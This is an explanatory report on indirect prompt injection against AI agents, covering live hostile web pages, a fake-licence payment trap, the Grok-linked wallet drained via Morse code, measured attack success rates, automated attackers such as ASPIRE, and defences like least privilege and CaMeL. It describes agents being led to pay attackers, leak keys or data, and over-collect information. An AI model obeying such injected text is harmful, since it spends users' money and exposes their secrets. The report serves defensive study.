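In a study published in April 2026, Google searched several editions of Common Crawl for prompt injections. It first looked for common phrases, then had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. It found many pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. Some authors only wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context.

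Google found a few injections that aimed to steal data, but they were crude, and the example it gave was a website author's experiment. It did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

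That spring, two companies that sell protection against these attacks published lists of live web pages containing them. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, uses the company's own monitoring data and describes 12 cases. The most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent) and getting past an AI content moderator (9.5 percent). One scam advert for military glasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it.

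Unit 42 says attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, but it knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled an ad checker in real use. It also rates severity by what the attacker wants, so a page with instructions for an agent to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent ever follows them.

The other list, Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten live pages that Sewani found by searching for phrases like those in the academic study. One page asked for an API key, but it may have been part of a puzzle, because it also told the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Sewani does not identify any victims.

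### Pages that ask an agent for money

Payments appear more often in these lists than stolen keys do. Unit 42 found pages with instructions for agents to buy a subscription, donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Forcepoint's list includes the same $5,000 page and another with a donation request. The lists overlap, so adding them together would count some pages twice.

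Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report from another seller of defences, describes a more carefully made trap:

1. The attacker publishes a page that looks like documentation for a Python software library, and fills it with search terms so that it ranks highly.
2. A developer's agent finds the page while trying to fix a programming error.
3. Hidden text and data meant for search engines tell the agent that the error comes from a missing licence, which costs $3.
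4. The agent can pay by card through Stripe or send about the same amount in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.
5. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displays a fake licence key.

This trap presents the payment as part of the agent's task, so a search for text telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions might miss it. The trap also targets people, because human visitors see the same payment options.

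Zscaler linked the page to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each of which led to a similar site. One of those sites was the running-shoe page that Unit 42 had listed in March. Seemingly separate cases may therefore be the work of one person or group.

Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then tested it on the page with 26 models, using no real money. Four of the models paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model.

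The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the price on the page, so there is no sign that an agent made them. The wallet would not show any card payments.

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry on the case in the organisation's AI incident monitor, nevertheless says the attacks resulted in financial losses and classes the harm as "realized". The entry labels its text as AI-generated. A victim count based on such entries would include people Zscaler did not find.

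### Attempts against agents in use

Microsoft saw hidden instructions in public GitHub repositories with AI agents. These are probably the best evidence of attempts against coding agents, because hostile text is stronger evidence in a place where real agents work than on a neglected website.

It can be hard to tell who is behind a prompt injection. Anand describes a GitHub project that invites autonomous coding agents to contribute and, in Anand's view, turns bug reports into prompt injection attacks. The project carries a notice that it is an academic study and that its bounties are only symbolic. That may be true, but a criminal could post the same notice.

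In its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), Check Point Research reports that detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of the prompts the company observed. Check Point Research, whose parent company sells defences, argues that long texts are more typical of attacks through outside content.

That is indirect evidence, because users who paste in long jailbreaks and companies that test their own systems also produce long malicious texts. The published summary doesn't give the number of prompts or customers. Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* doesn't separate these other sources of long malicious text from indirect prompt injection, and says in a headline that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold.

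Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with indirect prompt injection. This fits the growth Google measured, but it is evidence that criminals are preparing attacks, not that they have stolen anything with these tools.

### The wallet linked to Grok

The clearest loss on record happened in May 2026 and involved cryptocurrency. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had a wallet through Bankrbot, a separate program that carries out transactions when it reads commands in public posts.

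According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attack worked roughly like this:

1. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
2. Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply, which included Bankrbot's name.
3. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner.
4. Bankrbot sent the tokens to the attacker.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that an attacker took 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, from a crypto wallet linked to Grok. Most of the money was reportedly returned (TodayOnChain, *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok*).

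The serious mistake was letting Bankrbot treat anything Grok posted as an instruction to spend money, which made Bankrbot another confused deputy. Nobody stole the wallet's secret key, and Grok may have done nothing more than translate Morse code, which is a harmless task. Some details are uncertain because someone deleted the original message before CryptoSlate could examine it.

The AI Incident Database also has an entry for this theft and links to articles that give different amounts, so several records and headlines describe the same loss.

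The Cline incident may be another loss, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it began with prompt injection.

| Harm | Demonstration | Live text | Attempt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a home | Windows, boiler and lights | None in the web studies, which could not search calendars or messages | No sign of any, according to Google and the researchers | No sign of any |
| Stolen passwords and keys | Many products | A few crude requests | Hidden instructions in repositories that use agents | Cline, if the issue title was the way in |
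| Payments | Test purchases and transfers | Several pages, some by the same attacker | The message to Grok | The wallet linked to Grok, with most of the money reportedly returned |

### Are losses rare, or do people fail to notice them?

Known losses may be few because these attacks aren't yet profitable. Suppose 1,000 agents with unlimited wallets visited the fake library page, spread evenly across the 26 models that Zscaler tested. If each model behaved as it did in the test, about 154 agents would pay, and the attacker would earn roughly $460. Few real agents have unlimited wallets, so the income would probably be lower. A criminal who can attract that many visitors might earn more by asking human visitors for their card numbers.

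The injections found on live web pages are crude, which supports this explanation. If injection were already profitable, Google would probably have found more pages using the methods researchers had published. Google thinks attackers have held back because the attacks were difficult and agents were unreliable, and it expects attacks to become easier and agents more reliable.

The other explanation is that losses happen but nobody connects them to an agent. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suggests that attackers may deliberately choose amounts of $1 to $5. Such payments are too small to trigger a fraud alert and fit within an agent's usual spending limit. A user who does notice a strange $3 charge will probably report it as card fraud, and the bank has no obvious reason to ask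 which web pages an agent had read.

The Grok case also supports this explanation. Outsiders could work out what happened because the reply was a public post and the transfer was on a public ledger. If a private assistant had made a similar payment after reading an email, the only evidence might be a conversation that the user never checked.

The likelier explanation depends on the size and kind of loss. Large thefts are probably still rare, because someone who loses thousands of dollars usually tries to find out how. There could be many more small thefts than have been recorded. Key theft is somewhere in between, since the owner will notice a huge bill or a tampered release but may never learn how the thief got the key.

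Attacks on homes are probably rare, because they offer criminals little money. But a former partner might have other motives, and the victim may not recognise the attack. If the boiler comes on at night, for example, they may blame a faulty timer.

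## How often do current models obey injected instructions, and how much do training and filters help?

Injected instructions failed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios, The Decoder reported. In October 2026, a team mostly from Google got Gemini 3.7 Flash to obey injected instructions in about half of its tests. This difference is probably due more to the attacks than to the models, because older attack methods worked on the same Gemini model less than 1 percent of the time.

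### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. To measure it, a tester gives an agent an ordinary task, plants an instruction where the agent will read it, and checks what the agent does. The result depends heavily on how the tester sets this up:

- **Fixed or adaptive attacks.** With a fixed set, every model faces the same texts, but a developer may have trained its model on similar ones. An adaptive attacker rewrites the text after each failure, as a determined criminal would.
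- **Attempts or scenarios.** A tester can count the share of all attempts that succeed, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The second figure is usually much higher.
- **Tools.** An agent that can send email or run commands gives the attacker more to aim for than one that only writes summaries.
- **Safeguards.** Some tests cover the model alone, and others cover the finished product with its filters.

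The tester should also record whether the agent completed the user's task, because otherwise an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score.

### One try or a hundred

If an attack works 1 percent of the time and each try is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that every try fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In general, with a success rate of *p* per try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

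Real tries are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which can be compared with the formula:

| Tries | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Some combinations of task and attack are probably much harder than others, so repeating an attack that has almost no chance of working adds little. The measured figures fit a simple model in which 37 percent of cases never succeed and each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5 percent of the time, which would give 4.7, 34 and 63 percent. Other explanations could fit three numbers as well, but this one shows how the success rate can level off with repeated attempts.

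An adaptive attacker can use each failure to improve the next try. They can also test texts on their own copy of a popular agent until one works, then send only that text to other people. An average success rate of 1 percent could mean that 99 out of 100 texts never work and one nearly always does, in which case the attacker only needs to find that one.

### What the developers report

Developers publish many of these rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic gives a more detailed breakdown by setting than OpenAI does. The table combines Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 with figures from VentureBeat's reports on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's later system cards.

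| Setting | Model | What counts as a success | Without added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Opus 4.5 (2025) | Each attempt | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Each attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | At least one success in 200 tries | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The browser rate for Opus 4.8 is higher probably because the attacks had become stronger. It doesn't mean that Claude got worse, since on the newer test the rate without safeguards fell from 50.7 percent for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 5.9 percent for Mythos Preview.

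Attacks on coding agents succeeded less often. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without safeguards. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 reported that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41 percent of the time, compared with 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but had the higher rate, which again suggests that the test changed.

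On a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, 2.6 percent against Mythos 5, 2.8 percent against Fable 5 and 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. The 2.0 percent can be compared with the 33.6 percent for Opus 4.5 after 10 tries only if the attacks were the same.

The zero for Opus 5 in the browser is impressive, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 3 percent. The scenarios are also not a random sample of what criminals will try next year. Opus 4.8 had already reached zero across 129 environments with safeguards on and extended thinking (its mode for longer reasoning) off, but its rate was 0.5 percent with thinking on.

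OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI model that generates attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded an average of 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time.

OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Sol on October 7. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the model resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones. If GPT-5.6 Sol took the same test, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by about a quarter between the two models, while that of direct attacks fell by about four fifths. Indirect attacks matter more for an agent that reads email or web pages, and progress against them looks slower.

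Readers can't rank the two companies from these numbers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services, and gave a score in which higher is better. Anthropic's browser test used different attacks, tasks and numbers of tries. Either company's model could be more resistant to injection, even though one company's rate is 2.87 percent and the other's is 2.0 percent.

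None of these rates is for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they are a better guide to the previous generation of agents than to the newest.

### How training on injected examples works

Developers can train a model to resist injections by giving it practice:

1. The developer builds simulated mailboxes, web pages and other sources, and plants instructions in some of them.
2. The model attempts ordinary tasks that involve reading this content.
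3. A program scores each attempt. The model gets a high score for finishing the user's task without following the planted instruction, and a low score for obeying it or giving up.
4. Training adjusts the model to make the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The examples must also include documents that the model ought to act on, such as bills and recipes.

A fixed collection of attacks soon becomes too easy, so developers need new ones. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacking model, through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. This can produce far more attacks than people could write. But a model can learn to resist one attacker's style and still obey injected text written differently, so a good result against GPT-Red is weaker evidence of resistance than one against an attacker the model wasn't trained against.

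It's hard to tell how much of the progress comes from this training, because newer models also tend to be better at following the user's request in general. A new model isn't always harder to attack. In Anthropic's 2025 browser test, attacks succeeded 13.8 percent of the time against both Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards.

Training also leaves the underlying weakness in place, because the model still receives the user's request and the stranger's text in one sequence.

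### How a filter screens what the agent reads

A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, here text that contains an injected instruction and text that doesn't. When a tool returns a page or an email, the classifier scores it before the agent acts on it. If the score is above a threshold, the program can remove the text, warn the agent, or stop and ask the user.

Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 in every million public pages. At that rate, a classifier that catches 99 percent of injections and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless pages would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 8 injections it caught. An agent that stopped at every alarm would annoy its users, who might then turn off the filter or approve everything.

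Safeguards around the model can still help a lot. In Anthropic's 2025 browser test, the old safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, but the improved ones reduced it to 1.4 percent. The improved safeguards also reduced the rate for Sonnet 4, an older model, from 13.8 to 2.0 percent. Changing the safeguards made more difference than changing the model. The test measured the safeguards together, so these figures don't show how much a classifier alone would help.

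Safeguards help less when an attacker can try repeatedly. Given 200 tries, attackers got past Opus 4.6's safeguards more than half the time when the model was operating a computer. With safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser succeeded on 0.5 percent of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 independent tries would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Researchers showed in 2025 that attackers who adapt can defeat many published filters. Since then, developers have begun to include adaptive attackers in their own tests, and some report results after many attempts. The models have improved too, as the Google team found when it tried older automated attacks on a new model.

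### StakeBench: attacks on shopping agents

Developers choose the attacks in their own system cards, so outside tests are a useful check. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced StakeBench in June, which tests browser agents in a simulated online shop. The attacker can change only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product details.

The researchers wrote 22 attack templates, 13 of them indirect, and adapted each to 12 kinds of product. They ran the resulting 264 cases three times on each of four combinations of agent and model, for 3,168 runs. The table shows the results for indirect attacks.

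| Agent | Model | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% |
| Browser Use | GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Browser Use | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 45.3% |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than 1 point in Browser Use. The rate for a model tested alone may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for a product that uses it. GPT-5 was both one of the two models tested and the judge of whether each attack succeeded. It agreed with human reviewers about 91 percent of the time, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

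Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of the runs but disrupted the user's task in fewer than 19 percent, so checking only whether the agent completed the shopping would miss many successful attacks. Attacks that made the agent buy something were especially likely to leave the user's task intact.

These attacks also worked better when the attacker's goal resembled the user's. Instructions to buy another product of the same kind succeeded in 71 percent of runs with Browser Use and 79 percent with NanoBrowser. For a product of a different kind, the rates were 31 and 28 percent. Instructions to do something other than buy succeeded in 6 percent of runs with Browser Use and 28 percent with NanoBrowser. A dishonest seller trying to divert a purchase may therefore have an easier job than a thief who wants the agent to do something unrelated.

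Some agents avoided attacks only because they failed before reaching the injected text. One group of attacks succeeded in 70.8 percent of runs when Browser Use started from the shop's home page, and in 97.2 percent when it started at the injected text. Wang and colleagues conclude that a more capable agent could be at greater risk because it would reach the injected text more often, but that follows only if the agent is no better at resisting the text.

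One possible defence is to compare the parts of a page. When researchers gave a malicious negative review a positive rating, the attack's success rate with GPT-5 fell from 56 to 19 percent, but it stayed at 86 percent with Gemini. An attacker could avoid the mismatch by choosing a rating that fits the review.

Filters that read only text also miss claims placed in images. In a small test with three packs of Diet Pepsi, adding false promotional claims to the picture of the least popular pack raised how often agents chose it from 10 percent to 77 percent. Giving that pack a low rating reduced this to 23 percent.

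Both models were already old when StakeBench came out, and the test included no added defences, so its rates are probably too high for the best agents of late 2026 facing the same attacks. StakeBench does show that an attacker needs no special access to a shopping site.

### ASPIRE: searching for what still works

The Google team tested a newer model and a stronger attacker. In He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, the attacker is an automated system that studies an agent's tools and looks for routes from outside text to a harmful action. It works in a loop:

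1. It lists the places where a stranger could put text, such as a calendar, and the actions that could do harm, such as sending an email.
2. It chooses a place, a method and a harmful result, then writes the injected text and an innocent user request that will lead the agent to it.
3. It runs the test and records how far the attack got.
4. It uses the record to choose new tests. One part of the system looks for new kinds of weakness, and another builds on attacks that have partly or fully worked.

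The researchers tested ASPIRE, an automated attack method, in the simulated workplaces and accounts of AgentDojo and a newer test environment, AgentDyn. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, its highest success rates were 54.1 percent in AgentDojo and 44.6 percent in AgentDyn. Gemini 3.7 Flash also ran the attack in those tests. When three other models ran it, the rates ranged from about 16 to 42 percent. Three other automated methods succeeded in at most 0.7 percent of tests against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

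The older methods had high success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the newer model was harder to attack with them. But a developer who tested the newer model only with those methods might have concluded that prompt injection was nearly solved.

ASPIRE's successful attacks often looked like normal business. In one test, the instruction to redirect a payment looked like a routine bank notice. In another, the name of an empty Slack channel contained the injected text, and the agent invited outsiders to the workspace.

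The researchers also added three published defences, one at a time:

| Defence | How it works | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52.4% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart | 45.9% | 36.3% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with the user's request hidden, and treats actions that still occur as suspicious | 51.0% | 30.6% |
| PI-Guard | Uses a trained classifier to detect injections | 42.0% | 29.8% |

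PI-Guard, the best of the filters, stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that had worked before, far less than the reduction Anthropic reported for its browser safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards may be better, but they also faced a different attacker.

ASPIRE's 54 percent success rate is not an estimate of a household's risk, because the system chose the user's request as well as the injected text, whereas a real attacker has to guess what the user will ask. It also spent part of its effort repeating and extending successful attacks, which raises the rate. The number of different weaknesses is a better measure of what it found. With both parts working, it found 96 successful combinations of place, method and result. With only the part that builds on earlier successes, it found just 24 combinations, though its success rate was still 45.5 percent.

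ASPIRE's low cost is more worrying, at no more than about $2 for each weakness it found. Developers can use such a tool to find problems before release, but criminals could build one too, and they would need only one weakness that fits the way many people use an agent.

### Leaks with no attacker

An agent can leak data while following only its user's instructions. In June, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a joint government test of this problem, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund, with no injected instructions.

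Each institute built its own version of the tests, with tools for email, databases, files and other services. One language model played the user, and another answered 5 to 15 specific questions about the agent's actions in each task, such as whether an email contained an API key. None of the three agents completed every task correctly and safely. They often finished the task but looked up more information than they needed or sent it to the wrong people.

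Some agents in the institutes' tests seemed safe because they had failed at the task. An agent that never sends an email can't leak a secret in it, so Baek and colleagues left such cases out of the safety score and counted them separately. StakeBench had a similar problem with agents that never reached the injected text.

The joint test shows that a low attack success rate doesn't rule out harmful mistakes, though it doesn't measure resistance to injection. A filter that caught every injected instruction wouldn't stop an agent from sending a customer's file to the wrong person by mistake.

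Most published rates also describe a single task, so they leave out attacks planted in one session that take effect in another. None of the benchmarks that Chu's survey reviewed, up to April 2026, measured such attacks. The MemGhost tests in July covered one kind, a false memory planted by email.

### Is a low rate good enough?

Developers can argue that falling attack success rates make wide use reasonable, even if no defence is perfect. Anthropic released its browser extension more widely after cutting the rate, while calling prompt injection "far from a solved problem". People accept some risk from email and online shopping, and an agent that saves them time may also be worth some risk.

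A rough calculation supports this view. If an agent reads 100 random public pages a day and 8 pages in a million contain injections, it would meet one about every three and a half years. If it obeys 1 percent of the injections it meets, about 1 user in 340 would have an agent that obeyed one in a given year. Most of the injections now on the web would only make the agent produce nonsense.

By the same calculation, about 29,000 agents would obey an injection each year if there were 10 million users. Attackers also don't place their text at random. They can send it by email, put it on a popular page or wait until they have found a version that works. If the attacks became profitable, the number of injections could rise quickly, and the calculation would no longer hold.

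Critics object to treating the rate at which models obey injections as a measure of security. A security boundary, such as the rule that stops one website from reading another, should hold however often someone tries to cross it. When it fails, engineers look for the flaw and fix it. A model that obeys 1 percent of injections may have no single flaw to fix, and an attacker can keep trying. Willison argued in 2025 that catching 95 percent of attacks is a failing grade in web security. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

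The critics have the stronger case where one successful attack can do lasting harm, as with a password vault, a publishing token or a large bank transfer. ASPIRE suggests that finding a way in can take few resources. The developers' argument is more convincing for an agent that summarises public pages without access to private accounts, because a failure usually does the user little harm. For agents between these extremes, a rate of 1 percent may be acceptable if limits outside the model keep the damage small, but the rate alone can't show whether the risk is acceptable.

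## Which system designs keep a deceived agent from doing harm?

The designs in this section are based on the assumption that somebody will eventually fool the model. This is reasonable, since Willison reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks got past most of 12 published defences more than 90 percent of the time.

A limit enforced by ordinary software holds however persuasive the injected text is. If a program has no permission to open a window, it can't open one, whatever the model writes. OpenAI advises companies to work out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the worst thing it can do before somebody else has to make a decision. Every way of reducing that effect also prevents the agent from doing some useful work.

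### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent can read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request. If it reads instructions in the repository to install an unapproved package and disable a security test, the repository's rules block both. The agent may still propose a harmful change, but it can't merge that change into the product.

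The limits should cover actions as well as services. An agent that searches support tickets doesn't need permission to edit them. OpenAI warns that an update can add actions to a tool that used to be read-only, so somebody should review each new action before the agent can use it.

The timing of a limit matters too. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same limits but never obeys outside text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if injection lets an attacker learn nothing about the user's data that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's email, then a secret, and has a tool for sending messages. The result depends on when the system removes that tool:

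- **After both reads:** an injected instruction can send the secret before the tool disappears.
- **Between the email and the secret:** the secret is safe, but the instruction can send anything private that was already in the agent's memory.
- **Before the email:** the instruction can't send anything.

Dongol's computer-checked proof shows that removing the tools before the agent first reads untrusted content prevents leaks for every plan. It assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on a secret. The proof doesn't cover harmful actions such as opening a window, but removing the window tool early would prevent that for the same reason. An agent that loses its sending tool before reading an email can't reply to it.

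### Key brokers

A key broker is a separate program that uses a credential for the agent without showing it. A typical request would go like this:

1. The agent asks the broker to fetch a file from a private repository. The request contains no key.
2. The broker checks that the task allows this action at this address.
3. The broker adds the key, or a short-lived token for this task only, and sends the request.
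4. The broker returns the file to the agent.

A broker keeps the key out of the model's context, so the key can't leak from there. But Browser Use also hid passwords from the model, and an attacker could still make the program type them into the wrong site, so a broker has to send each key only to its proper address. It also has to run where the agent can't read its memory, since Copilot's secrets leaked from other processes on the same machine. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes a tool called nono that blocks sensitive files and keeps credentials out of the agent's process memory.

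A broker protects the key but doesn't prevent every misuse of it. A deceived agent can still ask the broker to delete a file, and the broker will do so if the task allows deletions. Such misuse is usually less harmful than a stolen key.

### Lists of permitted destinations

Some systems let an agent contact only the addresses on a list. This stops the agent from sending a secret to an attacker's unlisted server, but it fails if the agent can change something on a permitted site that the attacker can read. Coding agents have leaked keys through comments on GitHub, and Claude Code could leak secrets through Hugging Face's public download counts.

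Meta suggests a narrower rule for a travel assistant, which could open only web addresses from a trusted source, not ones it composed itself. The agent then can't leak a secret by adding it to the end of an address. It might still reveal something by which address it chooses, as in the Hugging Face attack, and it couldn't use a site where it has to compose a new address to see search results.

### Running logged out

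A logged-out browser agent can't misuse the user's accounts. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommended using Atlas's agent logged out for any task that doesn't need those accounts. For tasks that do, he advised making specific requests on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. He considered it riskier to ask the agent to review the user's emails and do whatever they require.

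Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, praised the logged-out mode but objected that the advice on logged-in work leaves a security decision to the user. He also tried Watch Mode, which is meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks away. Atlas kept working on GitHub and a banking site after he switched to another application.

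### What a confirmation approves

A confirmation protects the user only if it covers the exact action. Dongol gives the example of Alice, who approves a reply that her agent is about to send. If her approval covers the next use of the sending tool, an injected call can use up that approval by sending her private data first, and the system then blocks her own reply. If her approval covers only the exact message, a call with different content fails. An attacker who can measure when the reply arrives might still learn whether the private data matches the reply exactly, but this would rarely be useful.

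Users need to approve the details of an action as well as the action and its target. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) points out that an agent could write malicious content to a file the user had approved for editing. A payment screen should therefore show the payee, account number and amount, and ordinary software should copy them from the actual tool call. If the model writes the approval request, the attacker may control what the user believes they are approving, as happened with Gemini's voice assistant.

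Confirmations also take up the user's attention. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request a year is malicious, the user has to notice 1 request in 7,300. Asking only about costly or irreversible actions makes each request easier to take seriously, but a $3 payment to a criminal might then go through without approval.

### Separating the plan from the reading

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The planner calls the tools and never reads outside text. That text goes to a quarantined reader, which has no tools. The planner can pass the reader's results to a tool without seeing them.

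An attacker could still put a false account number in the envelope. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, therefore also tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design based on it, describes the main parts. Here is how they could handle a request to pay an electricity bill:

1. The planner writes a short program with three steps: read the bill, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
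2. An ordinary program, called the interpreter, starts to run these steps.
3. The quarantined model reads the bill and returns the amount and account number.
4. The interpreter labels both values as coming from the bill.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks a policy. In this case, the account number has to come from the user's saved payees.
6. The number came from the bill, so the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the user.

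An instruction in the bill to email the user's bank statements would also fail, because the planner's program has no email step. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL with similar policies, which required values such as the recipient or amount to come from trusted fields.

Somebody has to write these policies, and a strict one will block a genuine bill from a new supplier. Labels are also hard to maintain. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), labels can be lost when a model paraphrases or combines texts, but treating everything derived from outside text as untrusted could prevent much useful work.

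Tests of CaMeL have given different results. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30 percent of its tasks, compared with 64 percent without a defence. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested it with GPT-5.1 on a benchmark where agents run real shell commands. CaMeL stopped 54.8 percent of attacks, and the agent completed 77.0 percent of its tasks, compared with 98.4 percent without a defence.

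Both teams were presenting their own designs, so neither is a neutral judge, but the type of tool probably matters more. A policy can check a payment's recipient and amount, whereas one shell command can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's main idea to shell commands and found no clear fall in attacks, though it limits this conclusion to its own adaptation.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen can't know in advance what they will see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes a program with branches for different situations before anything reads the screen. What appears on the screen can still affect which branch runs, so the design also checks for manipulated observations.

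### Passing only numbers and choices

A planner can't agree on a meeting time if it isn't allowed to see the times on offer. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model send the planner whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. None of these can contain a new instruction. Their calendar agent works like this:

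1. The quarantined model reads an email from the other person and turns it into a list of standard time slots, such as "Friday 15:00".
2. The planner compares the slots with the user's calendar.
3. If none of them suits, the planner chooses other times, and a separate model that hasn't read the email writes the reply.
4. If one suits, the planner adds the meeting. It can insert the other person's description without reading it.

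The researchers also built a shopping agent and a bug-fixing agent:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The test used one fixed attack for each agent, which would normally be weak evidence. The zeros are more convincing here because those data types can't carry an attacker's sentence to the planner. With this restriction, the bug-fixing agent fixed about a third fewer bugs, because it got file names, line numbers and categories instead of the written report.

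Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that false information can still mislead the planner. Their shopping agent reduced each review to scores for support and relevance and used the medians, so one fake review would usually make little difference, but many could. It read the rest of the product page directly, so the design as tested doesn't protect against instructions in a seller's description. The calendar agent also creates a risk by saving the other person's description in the calendar, where a less secure assistant might read it later.

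### AgentSys

AgentSys gives its main agent more information but offers a weaker guarantee. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and returns a short answer, and the main agent never sees the rest. If the worker tries to call a tool that could change something, another model compares the call with the user's request. If that model rejects the call, the system removes text that looks like instructions and lets the worker try again.

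On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this defense reduced the attack success rate from 30.66 to 0.78 percent. The agent completed 64.36 percent of its tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent's 63.54 percent, but used about four times as many tokens. An attacker that revised its text after each failure succeeded 2.06 percent of the time overall and 6.94 percent on banking tasks.

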